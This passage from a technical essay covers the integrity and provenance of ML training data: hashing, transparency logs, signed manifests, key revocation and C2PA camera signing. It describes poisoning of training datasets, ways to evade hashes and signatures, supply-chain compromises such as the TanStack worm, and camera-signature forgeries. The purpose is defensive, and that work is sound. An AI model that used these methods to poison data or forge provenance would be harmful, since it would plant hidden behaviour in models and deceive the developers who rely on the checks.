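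The weak point is that Dahme builds the tree only after the program has generated the features. Dahme rates the annotation files, where the labels originate, as highly exposed to label changes. If an attacker alters 48 labels there before the tree exists, the root will be computed from the altered labels and the check will succeed. A curator can narrow this gap by hashing the recordings on arrival and the labels as soon as the annotators submit them.

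Dahme suggests publishing the root in a git repository, a certificate log or a blockchain. A git repository is a weak choice on its own because whoever controls it can rewrite its history, and only someone with an older copy would notice.

### The price of an exact match

Websites change their images for many innocent reasons, and any change to a file produces a different hash. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions, a Google dataset of 3.3 million captioned images for which they had the original files from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The team attributes most of the 1.8 million mismatches to harmless alterations such as resizing. A developer who insisted on exact matches would have lost two thirds of the dataset.

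The changes are sometimes harmful. In PubFig, a 2010 dataset of celebrity photographs, more than half of the images that still downloaded no longer matched their recorded hashes, and a face-recognition model could identify the person in only 46.8% of the changed images. Some websites had replaced the photograph with a placeholder. In FaceScrub, a similar dataset, the model could still identify the person in 88.2% of the changed images. A strict hash check would have discarded many unusable images from PubFig, but mostly usable ones from FaceScrub.

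A *perceptual hash* produces the same or nearly the same string for pictures that look alike, so a resized photograph still matches. COYO-700M comes with hashes of this kind. But this tolerance for small changes also helps an attacker, who can adjust the pixels of a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches that of the original. Forging a match this way is believed to be impractical for SHA-256, but no known perceptual hash offers similar security. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would save more of the data but would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

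The loss affects only people who download through old links. A curator who stores the items rather than links to them can distribute exactly the bytes that went into the tree, if copyright and privacy law allow it. A developer can also keep a private copy from the first download and hash that. This loses no images, but the hash can reveal only changes made after the download. If an attacker owned one of the domains by then, the private copy will contain the attacker's picture.

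### A curator with two datasets

The defence against split-view poisoning assumes an honest curator. Suppose the curator gives most developers a clean dataset with the root $r$, but gives one developer a version with 250 poisoned documents and a different root, $r'$. Each developer rebuilds the tree and gets the root that the curator supplied, so none of them detects the poisoning.

A public log makes this much riskier for the curator. The developers agree to refuse any dataset whose root is not in the log under the curator's name and a version number. If the curator logs only $r$, the victim will reject the poisoned version, whose root is $r'$. If the curator logs both roots, anyone who reads the log can see two roots for the same version. Someone must actually read the log, and each version must be allowed only one root, since otherwise $r'$ could pass for a routine update.

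Carlini and colleagues propose such a log for the addresses, captions and hashes of web datasets. They model it on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for websites' certificates that works much like Sigstore's. The log would give others a fixed version to examine, which the curator could not quietly replace after a complaint. It would not stop a curator from poisoning everyone's copy in the same way.

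However, the log's operator can deceive the victim in the same way as the curator. A dishonest operator keeps two versions of the log, each of which looks normal by itself, and shows the victim the one with $r'$ and everybody else the one with $r$.

To catch this, the developers need to compare what they have seen. Logs of this type are themselves Merkle trees, and whenever the log grows, the operator signs its new root, known as the log head. For any two heads of an honest log, the operator can produce a short *consistency proof* that the later log contains the earlier one unchanged. If the victim and another developer exchange heads and the operator can't produce such a proof, the two signed heads are evidence of fraud that they can show to anyone. The operator can't merge the two versions later, because neither can drop an entry that somebody has already seen. Comparing heads once, even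 by telephone months later, can therefore expose the fraud, so the operator has to keep the victim isolated indefinitely.

The call has to go through a channel the attacker doesn't control. An attacker who controls every channel can keep the developers apart and show each of them a different log, much as the adversary described by Barak and colleagues splits honest parties into groups. One remedy is to have independent *witnesses* check and countersign every new log head. A developer who already has the witnesses' public keys then accepts only heads that enough of them have signed. The attacker would have to corrupt those witnesses too, which may be easy if they all rent servers from the same company.

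A developer who can neither compare log heads nor rely on witnesses has to trust the log's operator. The operator then belongs in the inventory of trust anchors, alongside the certificate authorities.

### What maintainers have changed

The curators of six image datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, began to publish SHA-256 hashes of their images fairly quickly after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading such datasets, an option to check the hashes.

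Publishing hashes has little effect if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already included hashes before the team contacted the maintainers, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes when the team looked.

Common Crawl, a non-profit whose regular web crawls supply much of the text in language-model datasets, chose a blockchain for publishing its hashes. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single one can rewrite it. Common Crawl's partner, Constellation Network (2024), announced the blockchain's launch in December 2024, but in April 2025 Common Crawl (2025) still described publishing the hashes as a plan, with delivery expected later that year.

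With such hashes, a developer could confirm that a copy of the crawl from any server matches the one Common Crawl published, but still couldn't tell whether a page in it came from an attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who buys an expired domain from an earlier crawl can wait for the crawler to return, and can add links that lead it to more poisoned pages. Common Crawl has no moderators to revert these changes, so the attacker doesn't need to time the poisoning.

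Wikimedia has rebuilt part of its snapshot system, and an incident in September 2025 shows why better checks were needed. *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size* (OloffTheMeta, 2025) reported an oversized snapshot file of English Wikipedia. Another user found that the snapshot's hash files were far too small. An engineer suspected that a job had crashed and restarted several times, each time adding its output to the unfinished file. People noticed this accident because the file was about 50 gigabytes too big, a clue they would not have had if an attacker had changed a few articles.

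Wikimedia's new XML exports come with SHA-256 hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025), an entry in its public task tracker. SHA-256 replaces MD5 and SHA-1, two older functions for which researchers have produced different files with the same hash. But the export job writes the hashes to the same folder as the data, so a developer who downloads both gets no protection against an intruder who controls the server.

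In January 2026 Wikimedia released the new exports and stopped its mid-month snapshots (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). One snapshot a month gives a frontrunning attacker fewer opportunities than two. The new exports also draw on a table of current article versions that Wikimedia updates daily (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025). This may change how an attacker has to time an edit, but daily updates alone don't give moderators more time to review it. None of these entries mentions random ordering or a waiting period for corrections. The older system still produces the widely used file of article text, and its September 2025 file names show articles divided into consecutive ranges of ID numbers, as in 2022.

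### What a root proves at each attacker level

Suppose the curator logged the root of a dataset on 1 March and the developer checks the files against it in December.

| What the attacker controls | What a successful check proves | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Some sources | The files are the ones the curator hashed by 1 March | Supply false documents before the curator hashes them |
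| Every source | The files are the ones the curator hashed by 1 March | Make the whole dataset false before the curator hashes it |
| Every source and channel | The files are the ones the curator hashed by 1 March, if the developer has the genuine root | Alter documents on their way to the curator before hashing, withhold files, or hide new log entries |
| Every source, channel and trust anchor | Nothing | Replace the files, the root, the timestamp and the log together |

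When the attacker gained control often matters more than their level of control. If a dataset's hash is published in March, an attacker who takes over every source and channel in June is too late to poison it, but one who controlled a single small website in February can have a poisoned page in the dataset. The hash then protects that page as well as it protects the honest ones.

False data can also come from the organisation that publishes the dataset. In *fabricated data in posts xml for multiple all data dumps*, a user of the public archives of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, describes finding invented posts in them. One had an ID number above a billion, on a site with far fewer posts, and its web address led nowhere. If Stack Exchange had published a hash of that archive, the file would have matched it. The user found the posts by comparing the archive's content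 with the live website.

Removing a bad item from a dataset is also harder once the dataset is in a log. In a reply to an article in *The Atlantic* about publishers' removal requests, Common Crawl explains that it can't edit archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it filters the material out of later crawls and hides it from its public search tools. A curator who discovers poisoned documents has the same problem, and must publish a new version with a new root and persuade people to stop using the old one. If developers keep checking against the March root, the withdrawn data will still pass.

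At level 3, the developer's protection depends on how they got the root. A root is still good if the developer saved it in March, or if it is under a log head they can check with a key obtained earlier. A root first downloaded in December, without such a key, may come from the attacker along with the files. Even if the developer has the right key, the attacker can keep delivering an old log head, so the developer never learns that the curator has withdrawn a version. The developer can limit this by refusing any log head more than, say, a day old, but must then stop work whenever the attacker blocks the log.

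At level 4, the attacker still can't make a different file with the March root, but they don't need to, because they can replace every copy of the root the developer can consult.

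## Signing the dataset and each step of its processing

A root in a public log fixes the contents of a dataset, but it doesn't show who vouches for them. Anybody can add 250 poisoned documents to a dataset, compute a new root and publish it under a curator's name, unless the log and the developer both require the curator's signature. A signature ties the contents to a key and, through a certificate, to a named party. Training data often passes through several companies before it reaches a developer, and each can sign for the work it did.

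### A signed list of files

If a curator signs each file in a dataset separately, an attacker who can't forge signatures can still combine January's documents with June's labels, and every signature will be valid. The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, defends against these *mix-and-match* attacks, among others.

A *signed manifest* prevents this. The curator hashes each file, lists the file names and hashes in one document, and signs it. If someone changes or removes a file, or swaps in one from another version, the files no longer match the list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends manifests for models and says the same approach works for datasets. A computer can hash the files in parallel, and a developer who needs only some of them can check only those.

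The Model Signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation has turned this into a standard format. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the signature is in a separate file, so the curator doesn't have to alter the data, and one manifest can cover model weights, settings and datasets together. The curator can sign with a bare key, a conventional certificate or a Sigstore login.

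C2PA, the coalition behind the content credentials that the NSA recommends, has its own format. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests one credential for a dataset that consists of a single file, and a top-level credential that lists the files and their hashes for anything larger. A photograph can carry its credential inside the file, but most datasets are text or binary files that can't, so the credential goes into a separate "sidecar" file. C2PA also points out that an attacker can poison a model by changing which items go into the training and test portions, or the order in which the model sees them. A careful curator therefore signs the split as well as the files. (One of the guidance's examples names SHA-1 as its hash function, which nobody should copy.)

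### A statement for each step

Suppose supplier D collects 200,000 documents, company F filters out the spam, company L labels the rest by topic, and curator M merges the result with documents from supplier E. Each of them signs a statement about its own step. Let $m_D$ be the hash of D's manifest, $m_F$ the hash of the manifest after filtering, and so on. Then

$$s_D = \mathrm{Sign}_D(\text{collected},\ m_D)$$
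$$s_F = \mathrm{Sign}_F(\text{filtered},\ m_D,\ m_F,\ H(s_D))$$
$$s_L = \mathrm{Sign}_L(\text{labelled},\ m_F,\ m_L,\ H(s_F))$$
$$s_M = \mathrm{Sign}_M(\text{merged},\ m_L,\ m_E,\ m_M,\ H(s_L),\ H(s_E))$$

Each statement identifies its input and output and contains the hash of the previous statement. The developer checks the statements backwards from the merged dataset. If the input named in $s_F$ is not the output named in $s_D$, somebody changed the data in between. Nobody can later substitute a different $s_D$, because its hash would not match the one in $s_F$.

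*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype that creates such chains automatically. A program running beside the training pipeline hashes every input and output, and puts the hash of each input's statement into the output's statement. In preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning a small language model, this added less than 8% to training time, mostly from producing manifests.

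With the manifests in hand, a developer can catch some false statements without even having the documents:

| Step | Who may sign for it | What the developer can check from the manifests |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | D | Nothing, because there is no earlier manifest |
| Filtering | F | Every document in the output was also in the input |
| Labelling | L | The documents are unchanged, if the manifest hashes labels separately |
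| Merging | M | The output contains exactly the documents in the two inputs |

The check on filtering is worth running because a spam filter has no reason to add documents, so the check would catch an employee of F who slipped in 250. It works only if the filter leaves the surviving documents unchanged, and many filters also trim menus and advertisements from web pages, which changes the pages' hashes. The check also can't show whether F removed the right documents. F could delete every report that gives the lead figure as 18, and the developer would discover this only by rerunning the filter on D's original documents.

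### One verification from start to finish

Suppose the developer has received the filtered documents with F's statement and manifest.

1. **Certificate.** The developer checks that an authority whose key they already hold issued the certificate, that it names F, and that it was valid when F signed.
2. **Signature.** The developer checks that the signature matches the statement and the key in the certificate.
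3. **Hashes.** The developer hashes the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. The program should also reject any file that the manifest doesn't list, since a training program may read everything in the folder.
4. **Policy.** The developer checks that F is allowed to make this claim. F may sign for filtering, but if F's signature appears on a collection statement, the developer rejects it even though the cryptography is sound.

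The developer then does the same for $s_D$. CoSAI would move part of the fourth step to the front, so that the developer decides whether to trust the signer at all before hashing any files, which makes sense when there are terabytes of data. The developer considers the claims inside the statement last. CoSAI ends every claim with "as attested by identity A", a useful reminder that the first three steps establish only that F made the claim.

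Policy is the easiest step to leave out. Anyone with an email account can get a valid Sigstore certificate, so a program that accepts any valid signature will accept an attacker's. The verification command that Maruseac and colleagues show for Sigstore signatures takes the expected signer and login provider as inputs, so the developer has to find out from another source who the signer should be.

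Many programs that could check signatures don't. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested 25 popular package managers, the programs that download software components for developers, against a simulated compromised server that inserted malicious code into the downloads. The signing keys stayed safe, so signatures should have stopped the attack. Only one of the 25, the manager for the Go language, verified signatures by default. Six more could do it with extra configuration. Of the other 18, half lacked complete verification code and half had no signatures to check. Dataset signing is much newer, and there is little reason to expect better from it yet.

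### Keys that last and keys that expire

A supplier with a long-lived signing key has to keep it secret for years. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack on a software vendor as an example of what attackers can do with a leaked signing key. Distributing the public key is also difficult because, as Sigstore notes, users must be able to get it easily, but attackers must not be able to replace it on the way.

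Short-lived certificates like those the five suppliers used avoid both problems, because each supplier discards its key after signing. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes model-signing certificates that last just long enough to sign one model. The signature remains useful after the certificate expires because a public log records the two together, so a verifier can confirm that the signing took place before the expiry.

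The drawback, as with the five suppliers, is that the login provider becomes a trust anchor. A long-lived key is probably better for a large company that has a hardware device for storing keys, while the login is probably better for a three-person data supplier that would otherwise keep its key in a file on a laptop. A cautious developer can ask for both signatures.

### Signing early and checking late

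Signatures, like hashes, can't reveal changes made before signing or after the last check. CoSAI therefore advises producers to sign as early as possible, and optionally again at publication, and advises users to verify immediately before loading the files. Insiders are a real threat. An intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sabotaged models inside the company.

Checking before every use takes time, and Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, tried to reduce it by hashing the data on the graphics processor as it arrives there for training. Training programs shuffle their data and mix documents from different suppliers in each batch, which is inconvenient for a Merkle tree because its root depends on the order. Sentry uses a *lattice hash* instead, which adds up the hashes of the individual items. For two sets with no items in common,

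$$\mathrm{LtHash}(S_1 \cup S_2) = \mathrm{LtHash}(S_1) + \mathrm{LtHash}(S_2)$$

The program keeps a running total for each supplier, which doesn't depend on the order of the batches. After loading every batch, it compares each total with the one the supplier signed.

With batches of 32 items, these checks took 13% of the time spent loading and preparing data for a set of 50,000 small images, and 5% for a set of about 40,000 texts. On an ordinary processor, the shares were 41% and 76%. Increasing the number of suppliers from one to 128 made the checks about 15% slower. Both datasets are tiny compared with those used to train language models, so the time needed to check a trillion tokens is a guess, but it looks manageable.

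Sentry can detect tampering only after the model has trained on every batch, because its totals aren't complete until then. If they don't match, the developer has to discard the run or return to an earlier checkpoint. As Gan and Ghodsi describe it, the hash of an image covers the picture but not the label stored next to it, so an attack like Dahme's relabelled trucks would go undetected unless the developer adds the label to the hashed data. Gan and Ghodsi also assume that the signers, the verifier's software and the key infrastructure are secure. The attacker in their model can tamper with files on a hosting site, on the network or on the developer's own disk, but can't get anyone to sign the wrong thing.

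### A stolen key

The simplest way for that last assumption to fail is for a thief to copy the signing key. The thief can then sign any file as the supplier, and nobody can tell from the signature that the supplier did not make it.

Developers often leak secrets, even into training data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the company Truffle Security searched every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. One was a key for Amazon's cloud service that somebody had pasted into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in a public collection of chats, and about 18 copies of it were online.

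These were passwords and access tokens, not signing keys. The scan found 237 tokens with permission to write to Hugging Face. Whoever holds one can probably replace files in somebody's account but can't sign the replacements, so a developer who checks signatures would notice. The 130 GitHub tokens that could rewrite automated workflows are more worrying, because many projects use such workflows to build and sign their releases. A thief who can edit the workflow can have it sign a malicious release without seeing the key.

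### A certificate in the wrong hands

An attacker can also obtain a new certificate in the supplier's name without the supplier's key. One way is to break into the login provider. An easier way is to buy a domain that the supplier has let lapse, as described in the previous section, then receive email sent to it, reset the supplier's password and log in as the supplier. The certificate authority then follows its procedure correctly but issues the certificate to the attacker.

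Faults in the login system itself can have similar effects. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports a flaw at npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. Trusted Publishing lets a project's build system publish with short-lived tokens instead of a stored password. The exposed packages had about 10 million downloads.

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* tells signers to watch the public log for unexpected uses of their names. This helps only suppliers who still exist and check the log, and the former owner of a lapsed domain may do neither.

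### An honest signer deceived

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries. All of the files carried valid signed provenance. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for building software, explains how the attackers did it.

1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. A misconfigured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges before anyone had approved it.
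2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded components that TanStack's workflows shared.
3. The official release workflow later loaded the cache and ran the malicious files.
4. The files searched the build machine's memory, found the workflow's login token and used it to sign and publish the packages.

The provenance correctly listed TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the GitHub machine that ran it. A policy that accepted only packages from the expected builder would have accepted every one. The worm went on to spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

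Some reports overstated SLSA's failure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* quotes a security firm that described the provenance as Level 3. SLSA replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which shows where a package was built but doesn't require builds to be isolated from each other. Level 3 forbids builds from altering each other's caches and prevents the build from accessing the signing credentials, so a platform that met it would have blocked this attack. The reply is fair, but SLSA also says that an attacker who controls the code inside a trusted builder can still produce provenance that conforms to the rules.

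In July, *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) listed changes GitHub had made against such attacks, but more cases followed. *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Socket, 2026) describes ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another case in September.

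Data pipelines have the same weakness. If company F's filter loads a list of trusted websites from a shared folder, an attacker who edits the list decides what gets through, and F signs the result in good faith. One defence that SLSA suggests for software is to have an independent party repeat the build on its own machines and compare the output. This also suits data filtering. A second company could run F's published filter on D's documents and check whether it gets the same root, though nobody can repeat the work of human labellers so exactly.

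The TanStack attack also left evidence outside the signed record. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, because a test caught a problem after the attackers had stolen the token. SLSA estimates that an alert on releases from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

### A dishonest signer

If supplier D plants 250 poisoned documents among its 200,000, the certificate, signature and hashes are still valid, and the dataset still satisfies the policy. Spoczynski and colleagues list such producers among the attackers they consider, along with producers who leave some of their inputs out of the record. *Atlas* can expose an undeclared input if the data enters while its recording program is running. If D added the poisoned documents beforehand, the chain begins with the poisoned dataset and doesn't show the addition.

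CoSAI's answer is for the user to stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied. This deters a supplier with a reputation to protect, and the signed statement is good evidence in a lawsuit. Losing trust does little to deter someone who registered a company last month to make a single sale. The developer also has to discover the lie first, which is hard when the attack is a backdoor.

The chain is more useful for limiting the damage afterwards. One aim of *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025), a conference talk on extending Model Signing to datasets, is to let a company find out which of its models were trained on a dataset that later proved to be poisoned. A complete chain lets a developer identify those models in minutes instead of possibly having to retrain all of its models.

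At level 2, where the attacker controls every source, every supplier is in D's position, and the signatures prove only who supplied the false documents. At level 3 the attacker also controls F, L and M, because anyone who handles data on its way to the developer is a channel. A perfect chain of signatures then proves only that the holders of those keys signed it. At level 4 the chain doesn't even prove that the named companies were involved.

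### Revoking a key

Suppose D has signed documents with the same key since January 2024. A thief copies the key on 10 June 2026, and D notices on 20 September. D then *revokes* the key by announcing that verifiers should no longer accept it. A developer now has to decide what to do with the signatures already made with it.

Rejecting all of D's signatures is safe but discards every honest document D ever signed. To keep those documents, the developer needs to know the time $t$ when each signature was made and the time $c$ when the key was compromised. The developer then accepts only signatures with $t < c$.

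The thief can write any date inside a signed file, so $t$ has to come from somebody else, such as a timestamping service, a public log or the developer's own record of an earlier download. If D made a signature in 2025 and nobody timestamped it, the developer can't distinguish it from a forgery made last week. Suppliers should get every signature timestamped on the day they sign, because a later timestamp can't prove the signature existed that day.

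The date $c$ is harder to set. If D announces 20 September, the day of the discovery, verifiers will accept every forgery from the previous 102 days. If D cautiously announces 1 January, they will reject five months of honest signatures. D's evidence for the date may consist of server records that the thief could have edited. D may also have a motive to lie, since a supplier caught selling poisoned data can claim that somebody stole its key just before the sale. If the stolen key can sign the announcement, the thief can choose a date that suits him. D should therefore keep a separate key offline for signing such announcements. That key can also certify the replacement key, which the stolen key can no longer do.

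Requiring every signature to appear in a public log makes the problem much smaller. If D kept its own list of what it signed, it can go through the log and disown the entries it didn't make, without guessing a date. Short-lived certificates work well with such a log because they leave no old key to revoke. Sigstore designed its certificate authority to avoid revocation, and it relies on the log to identify what a compromised account has signed. However, forged entries stay in the log permanently (KubeCon talk announcement, 2025). Developers therefore need D's list of disowned entries and must know that it came from D. An attacker who controls the channels can keep the list from reaching them.

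### Leaving things out

An attacker who can't forge signatures can still choose which signed items reach the developer. Suppose the water company tests the same tap every month and signs each report separately. Nine reports give 4 micrograms of lead per litre and three give 18, for an average of 7.5. If the attacker withholds the three high ones, the developer receives nine genuine reports with valid signatures and an average of 4.

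A signed count exposes this. If the company also signs a statement that it issued twelve reports that year, the developer knows that three are missing, though not what they contained. A supplier who delivers data in batches can include in each signed statement a sequence number, the number of documents and the hash of the previous statement. A developer who receives batches 1 to 6 and 8 to 14 can then see that batch 7 is missing.

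Version numbers also help against *replay*, in which the attacker delivers an old signed version in place of the current one. The old version might contain poisoned documents that the curator has since removed. *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, requires every signed update for a device to carry a higher number than the last, and allows the date and time to serve as that number. The device refuses any update with a lower number than one it has already received. A developer buying from D for the first time has no earlier number to compare, and so can't tell that version 3 is out of date.

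Sequence numbers don't reveal that the latest batches are missing. If D has published 14 batches and the attacker withholds everything after the eleventh, the developer sees an unbroken series from 1 to 11. The Update Framework calls this an *indefinite freeze* attack. As with an outdated log head, the remedy is for D to sign a short statement every day with the number of the latest batch. The developer stops trusting the series when the newest statement it has received is too old.

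Numbering the batches makes a *fast-forward* attack possible, in which someone who can sign as D, even for an hour, issues a batch numbered one million. The developer's program then rejects D's real fifteenth batch as out of date, and D has to persuade every customer to reset the count by hand.

These measures cover only what the signer chose to count. The curator can drop inconvenient documents before numbering the rest, just as the water company's technician can discard a sample before giving it a number.

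## Proving that a record came from a particular camera, sensor or website

A chain of signed statements starts with a supplier's own account of where the data came from, such as a water company's claim that an instrument measured the figure in its report. Two techniques are meant to start the proof where the data originates. A camera or other sensor can sign its readings, and a person who downloads a record from a website can prove to others that the website sent it.

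### How a camera signs a photograph

Some Nikon, Leica and Sony cameras and Google's Pixel phones can sign photographs with C2PA's content credentials, though the details vary.

1. The manufacturer certifies a signing key that the camera stores.
2. The photographer presses the shutter. The sensor records the light, and the processor turns the readings into an image file.
3. The camera hashes the file and writes a *manifest*. In C2PA's usage this is a block of metadata about one file, not a list of files. It contains the hash and some *assertions*, for example that a camera captured the image at a certain time and place.
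4. The camera signs the manifest and attaches it to the file.
5. If a connection is available, a timestamping service signs a statement that the camera's signature existed at a certain time.

Later, a program called a *validator* recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted issuers. Whether the assertions are true still depends on the camera and the person holding it.

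Resizing the photograph breaks the exact match, as it does in web datasets, so C2PA also allows looser, less secure matching by perceptual hash or watermark. The camera's signature doesn't cover a caption that somebody adds later, so an attacker could carry out Carlini and colleagues' apple attack with a genuine signed photograph.

### The Nikon that signed a pug

In late August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken, as reported in PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*. Horshack owned two Z6 IIIs and had enabled signing on only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!", then moved the memory card to the signing camera. The Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode blends two pictures, the first of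 which can come from the card. Horshack took the second with the lens cap on, so the blend showed only the graphic. The camera signed it, and a public validator accepted it.

The attack didn't require breaking any cryptography, because a Nikon camera signed whatever its multiple-exposure mode produced, including material from another camera. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Horshack then got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

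The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners synchronised them with Nikon's cloud service. Nikon therefore told its users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. But the available validators did not check for revoked certificates by default, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*. When Horshack forced the check, his forgeries failed it.

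Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025 in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). When they tested the forgery months later, Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature as valid, while another validator reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. Nikon's service was still disabled a year after the suspension, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). The list of changes in the camera's October 2026 firmware, published in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026), doesn't mention signing.

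### Replaceable dates and unsigned bytes

Golaszewski and colleagues, one of whom works at the NSA, also carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, modelling the exchange of messages mathematically to look for attacks. In C2PA's design, the camera's signature protects the picture and the timestamp protects the camera's signature, but nothing the camera signs refers to the timestamp. An attacker can therefore replace the timestamp, and validators will display the new date without a warning. An honest timestamping service signs only the current time, so the attack makes old pictures look recent. For example, an attacker could pass off a photograph of last year's lead reading as this week's.

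C2PA lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the hash, so an attacker can make a recent picture look old by changing those parts after signing. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) used this to publish a picture of a lottery's winning numbers with a valid timestamp from hours before the draw, even though the timestamping service had worked correctly. A developer who hashes and timestamps the whole file avoids this problem from that moment on.

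Exclusions exist partly so that photographers can delete private details such as their location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the GPS coordinates in an excluded part, and Golaszewski and colleagues replaced them with a false location, which a validator then displayed. C2PA also makes revocation checks optional for privacy reasons. A validator that checks must query a server about the certificate, because C2PA forbids downloadable lists of revoked certificates. The team argues that such lists would protect privacy better than queries.

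They also found that different validators gave contradictory verdicts on the same file. C2PA's conformance programme certifies products largely on the makers' own reports, without examining the code. Some legitimate signatures also stop validating. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

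C2PA doesn't appear to have published a direct reply. Version 2.3 of its specification (January 2026) and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the changes the team suggested, but the team says version 2.4 (April 2026) addressed none of its concerns. It advises against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. A developer who checks revocation separately and ignores the excluded fields can avoid some of these faults, but not the ones inside the camera.

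### A valid signature and an AI watermark

Someone who signs a picture with editing software can also leave out an inconvenient fact. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) left out the fact that an AI model had made the pictures. They generated 500 images, embedded an invisible watermark that identifies a picture as AI-generated, and signed the images with a manifest that mentioned only an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor". C2PA's guidance for implementers asks for the type of source when a manifest records the creation of new content, but this manifest recorded an edit. The signature check and the watermark check both succeeded, although their results contradicted each other.

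Nemecek and colleagues propose a check that compares the results of manifest validators and watermark detectors, since neither tool examines the other's evidence. The check correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including 1,500 that the team had compressed, cropped or degraded before signing.

The perfect score is little evidence of how the check would perform against a determined attacker, who would remove the watermark first. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks, and a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. The joint check can also wrongly flag a real photograph if somebody adds an AI watermark to it and signs the result as an edit. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), warns of such *reversal attacks*, which make authentic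 material look synthetic or synthetic material look authentic. A developer who filters AI-generated pictures out of a training set could lose real ones this way.

### An attacker who owns the camera

A data supplier can keep its signing key on a guarded server, but a camera's key is stored in a device held by the photographer, who may be the attacker. Jang (2025), in *Signing Right Away*, notes that the security firm ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras. Anyone with such a key can sign any file on an ordinary computer.

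Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance, and that manufacturers need to build secure enclaves into the hardware. This warning comes from a supporter of the C2PA standard, Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA. Since version 2.3, C2PA's signing certificates can indicate how well a device protects the signing process, and Young and colleagues want validators to show users that level of protection.

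Google's Pixel Camera app has the highest security rating that C2PA currently defines, but in August 2026 *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated image that a validator accepted as an unedited photograph from the app. The app relies on the phone's operating system to stop the owner from feeding it other files, but an owner who exploits a flaw in the phone can take over the operating system. Google can patch software flaws, but Buchanan argues that it can't realistically repair hardware flaws in phones it has already sold.

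A phone's signature is therefore weak evidence of where a photograph came from if the phone's owner is willing to break into it. It can still deter casual cheating, for instance by contributors whom a developer pays a few cents per photograph.

### Photographing a screen

Suppose a manufacturer fixes all of this, so that nobody can extract the key, the camera signs only what its sensor has just recorded, and every validator checks for revocation. A forger can still photograph an AI-generated picture displayed on a good monitor. The signature will be valid and the manifest correct, because the camera did capture that light at that time. At half a minute per picture, one person could sign a thousand forgeries in about eight hours.

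A photograph of a screen usually contains traces of the screen. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026), which proposes a way to stop phones from forwarding photographs of other people's screens, lists these traces as wavy interference patterns, uneven lighting, distorted geometry, blur and shifted colours. A program can look for them, but a forger can adjust the lighting and angle to reduce them, and can discard every attempt the program catches.

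Another approach is to measure depth. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, its 3D verification can tell a real three-dimensional subject from a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026, the service covers only still images. Measuring depth doesn't help if the real subject is also flat, like a printed laboratory report or the display of a lead meter. A forger can also build a three-dimensional scene, or fill the glass under the tap with bottled water.

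### Signing closer to the sensor

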